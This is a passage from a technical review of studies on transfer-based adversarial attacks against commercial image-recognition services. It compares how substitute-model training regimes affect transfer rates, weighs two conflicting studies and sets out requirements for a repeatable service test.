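|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 10.8% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Mixup | 10.8% | 39.6% | 33.8% |
| Label smoothing | 12.0% | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Ordinary | 13.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Explicit gradient regularization | 13.4% | 56.2% | 56.6% |
| SAM | 16.4% | 59.2% | 68.2% |
| Jacobian regularization | 22.6% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Input gradient regularization | 23.6% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
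| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 16.2% | 61.2% | 79.0% |
| SAM and input gradient regularization | 28.4% | 63.8% | 93.4% |

The size of the effect depends on the service. Compared with ordinary training, the best combination raises the rate by 41 points on Alibaba, 15 on Amazon and 10 on Baidu.

The order is much more stable. To compare it with the laboratory order, the experimenter can rank the *k* regimes by their average rate on the laboratory targets, rank them again on the service, and take the difference *d* between each regime's two ranks. Spearman's rank correlation is then

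$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the ten regimes in the table, taking the laboratory rates at 16/255 and the strongest augmentation settings, the correlation is 0.96 for Alibaba, 0.98 for Baidu and 0.90 for Amazon. Most of the agreement comes from the broad pattern, in which the augmentations and label smoothing rank below ordinary training and the regularizers at or above it. The order within the top group is less reliable. SAM with Jacobian regularization ranked second in the laboratory but fifth on Amazon.

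These correlations are not an independent replication, because Zhang and colleagues submitted examples from the same substitutes they had tested in the laboratory. A network that happened to be an unusually good substitute would tend to rank high in both tests. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests a single batch of 500 images. At that size, the 95% interval for the difference between ordinary training and CutMix is about 23 ± 6 points on Alibaba but 2.6 ± 4.0 on Amazon, before allowing for variation between seeds. At 8/255, Amazon's rates for all regimes are between 7.8% and 11.4%, too close together to rank.

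The targeted results show why a service test needs clean images as a baseline. On Amazon, examples from the ordinary substitute had a targeted rate of 23.0% at 8/255, far above the untargeted rate of 9.4%. Doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 raised the targeted rate only to 23.8%. Amazon may therefore have returned labels that counted as the target class for many of the images before the attack, but the published results do not include the clean-image rate needed to check this.

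### How far the two studies conflict

Zhang and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Mao and colleagues, but the two groups mean different things by "augmentation", so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Mao and colleagues flipped, rotated, shifted and recolored images without changing the labels. The methods that greatly reduced transfer for Zhang and colleagues all change labels. Cutout, which leaves labels unchanged, lowered the transfer rate from 53.8% to 48.4% on Baidu and from 13.4% to 13.0% on Amazon. With 500 images, either difference could be due to chance.

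In Zhang and colleagues' test, adversarial training with a budget of 1 worked better than with a budget of 5 on all three services. Mao and colleagues compared substitutes with and without adversarial training but did not vary its strength, so they could not have seen transfer rise and then fall as the strength increased.

Several features of the larger study would also hide an effect of training:

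- In the object task, the pretrained substitutes kept all their layers fixed except the last, so augmentation and adversarial training could hardly change what they had learned. The regression fits this: augmentation raised the misclassification rate by 1.4 points for a ResNet-18 without pretraining and by nothing for a pretrained one.
- The estimates average over nine attacks. A gain of 9 points that occurred with only one of them would appear as a gain of 1 point.
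- The budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, large enough for random changes to cause many errors. Mao and colleagues also tested random patterns that changed every pixel value by the full budget, redrawing each until it fooled the substitute or they had made 1,000 attempts. The misclassification rates were 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon, all higher than the average for the nine attacks on the same service.

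The last result suggests that the errors in this study depended heavily on how much the image changed. The substitute's training mainly affects the direction of the change, so it had less chance to affect the errors.

Even so, these differences may not explain everything. Mao and colleagues' regression gives a misclassification rate of about 7% on Alibaba for PGD examples from a substitute with no pretraining, augmentation or adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues measured 52.2% there for their ordinary substitute, with a smaller budget. The two studies used different images and substitutes. Alibaba may also have changed its model between the tests, and nobody outside the company can rerun the earlier version to check.

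On balance, the evidence suggests that the substitute's training also matters for attacks on commercial services, at least for label-changing augmentation and penalties on input sensitivity. The gaps on Alibaba and Baidu are too large for image sampling to explain. But the evidence comes from one set of substitutes, and on Amazon only the larger gains are distinguishable from noise.

### What a repeatable test would need

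More recent service tests do not necessarily address this question. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested Baidu's service with 60 images and an Inception-v3 substitute, but varied the attack rather than the substitute's training. It reported results under two criteria, one that counted an error when the top label was wrong and a stricter one based on the top five labels. Its new attack beat the others by at least 5 percentage points under both. With 60 images, however, 5 points is three images, and the 95% confidence interval for a single rate near 50% is about ±13 points.

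A test of training regimes should include several substitutes per regime, trained with seeds not used in the laboratory ranking. Before submitting any images, the experimenter should write down the expected order, the accepted labels, and the confidence threshold. Every batch should include the clean images and copies with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, as baselines. If two regimes have rates near 13%, as on Amazon, measuring their difference to within 2.5 points takes about 1,400 images per regime, not counting variation between seeds.

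The experimenter should control separately for changes to the service. Mao and colleagues note that Amazon says its service keeps learning from new data. If the experimenter tests one regime in March and another in June, an update in between could look like an effect of the substitute's training. Mixing the regimes in random order within one session avoids this, and repeating the session months later shows whether the ranking lasts. The experimenter should also run the same files through fixed local networks, whose predictions cannot change, to confirm that any later difference comes from the service.

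The published record should include the date and every label and score the service returned for each image. Other researchers could then apply a different threshold or list of accepted labels without querying the service again, and check whether the ranking depends on those choices. Mao and colleagues told the companies about their experiment and received confirmation from Amazon and Baidu.
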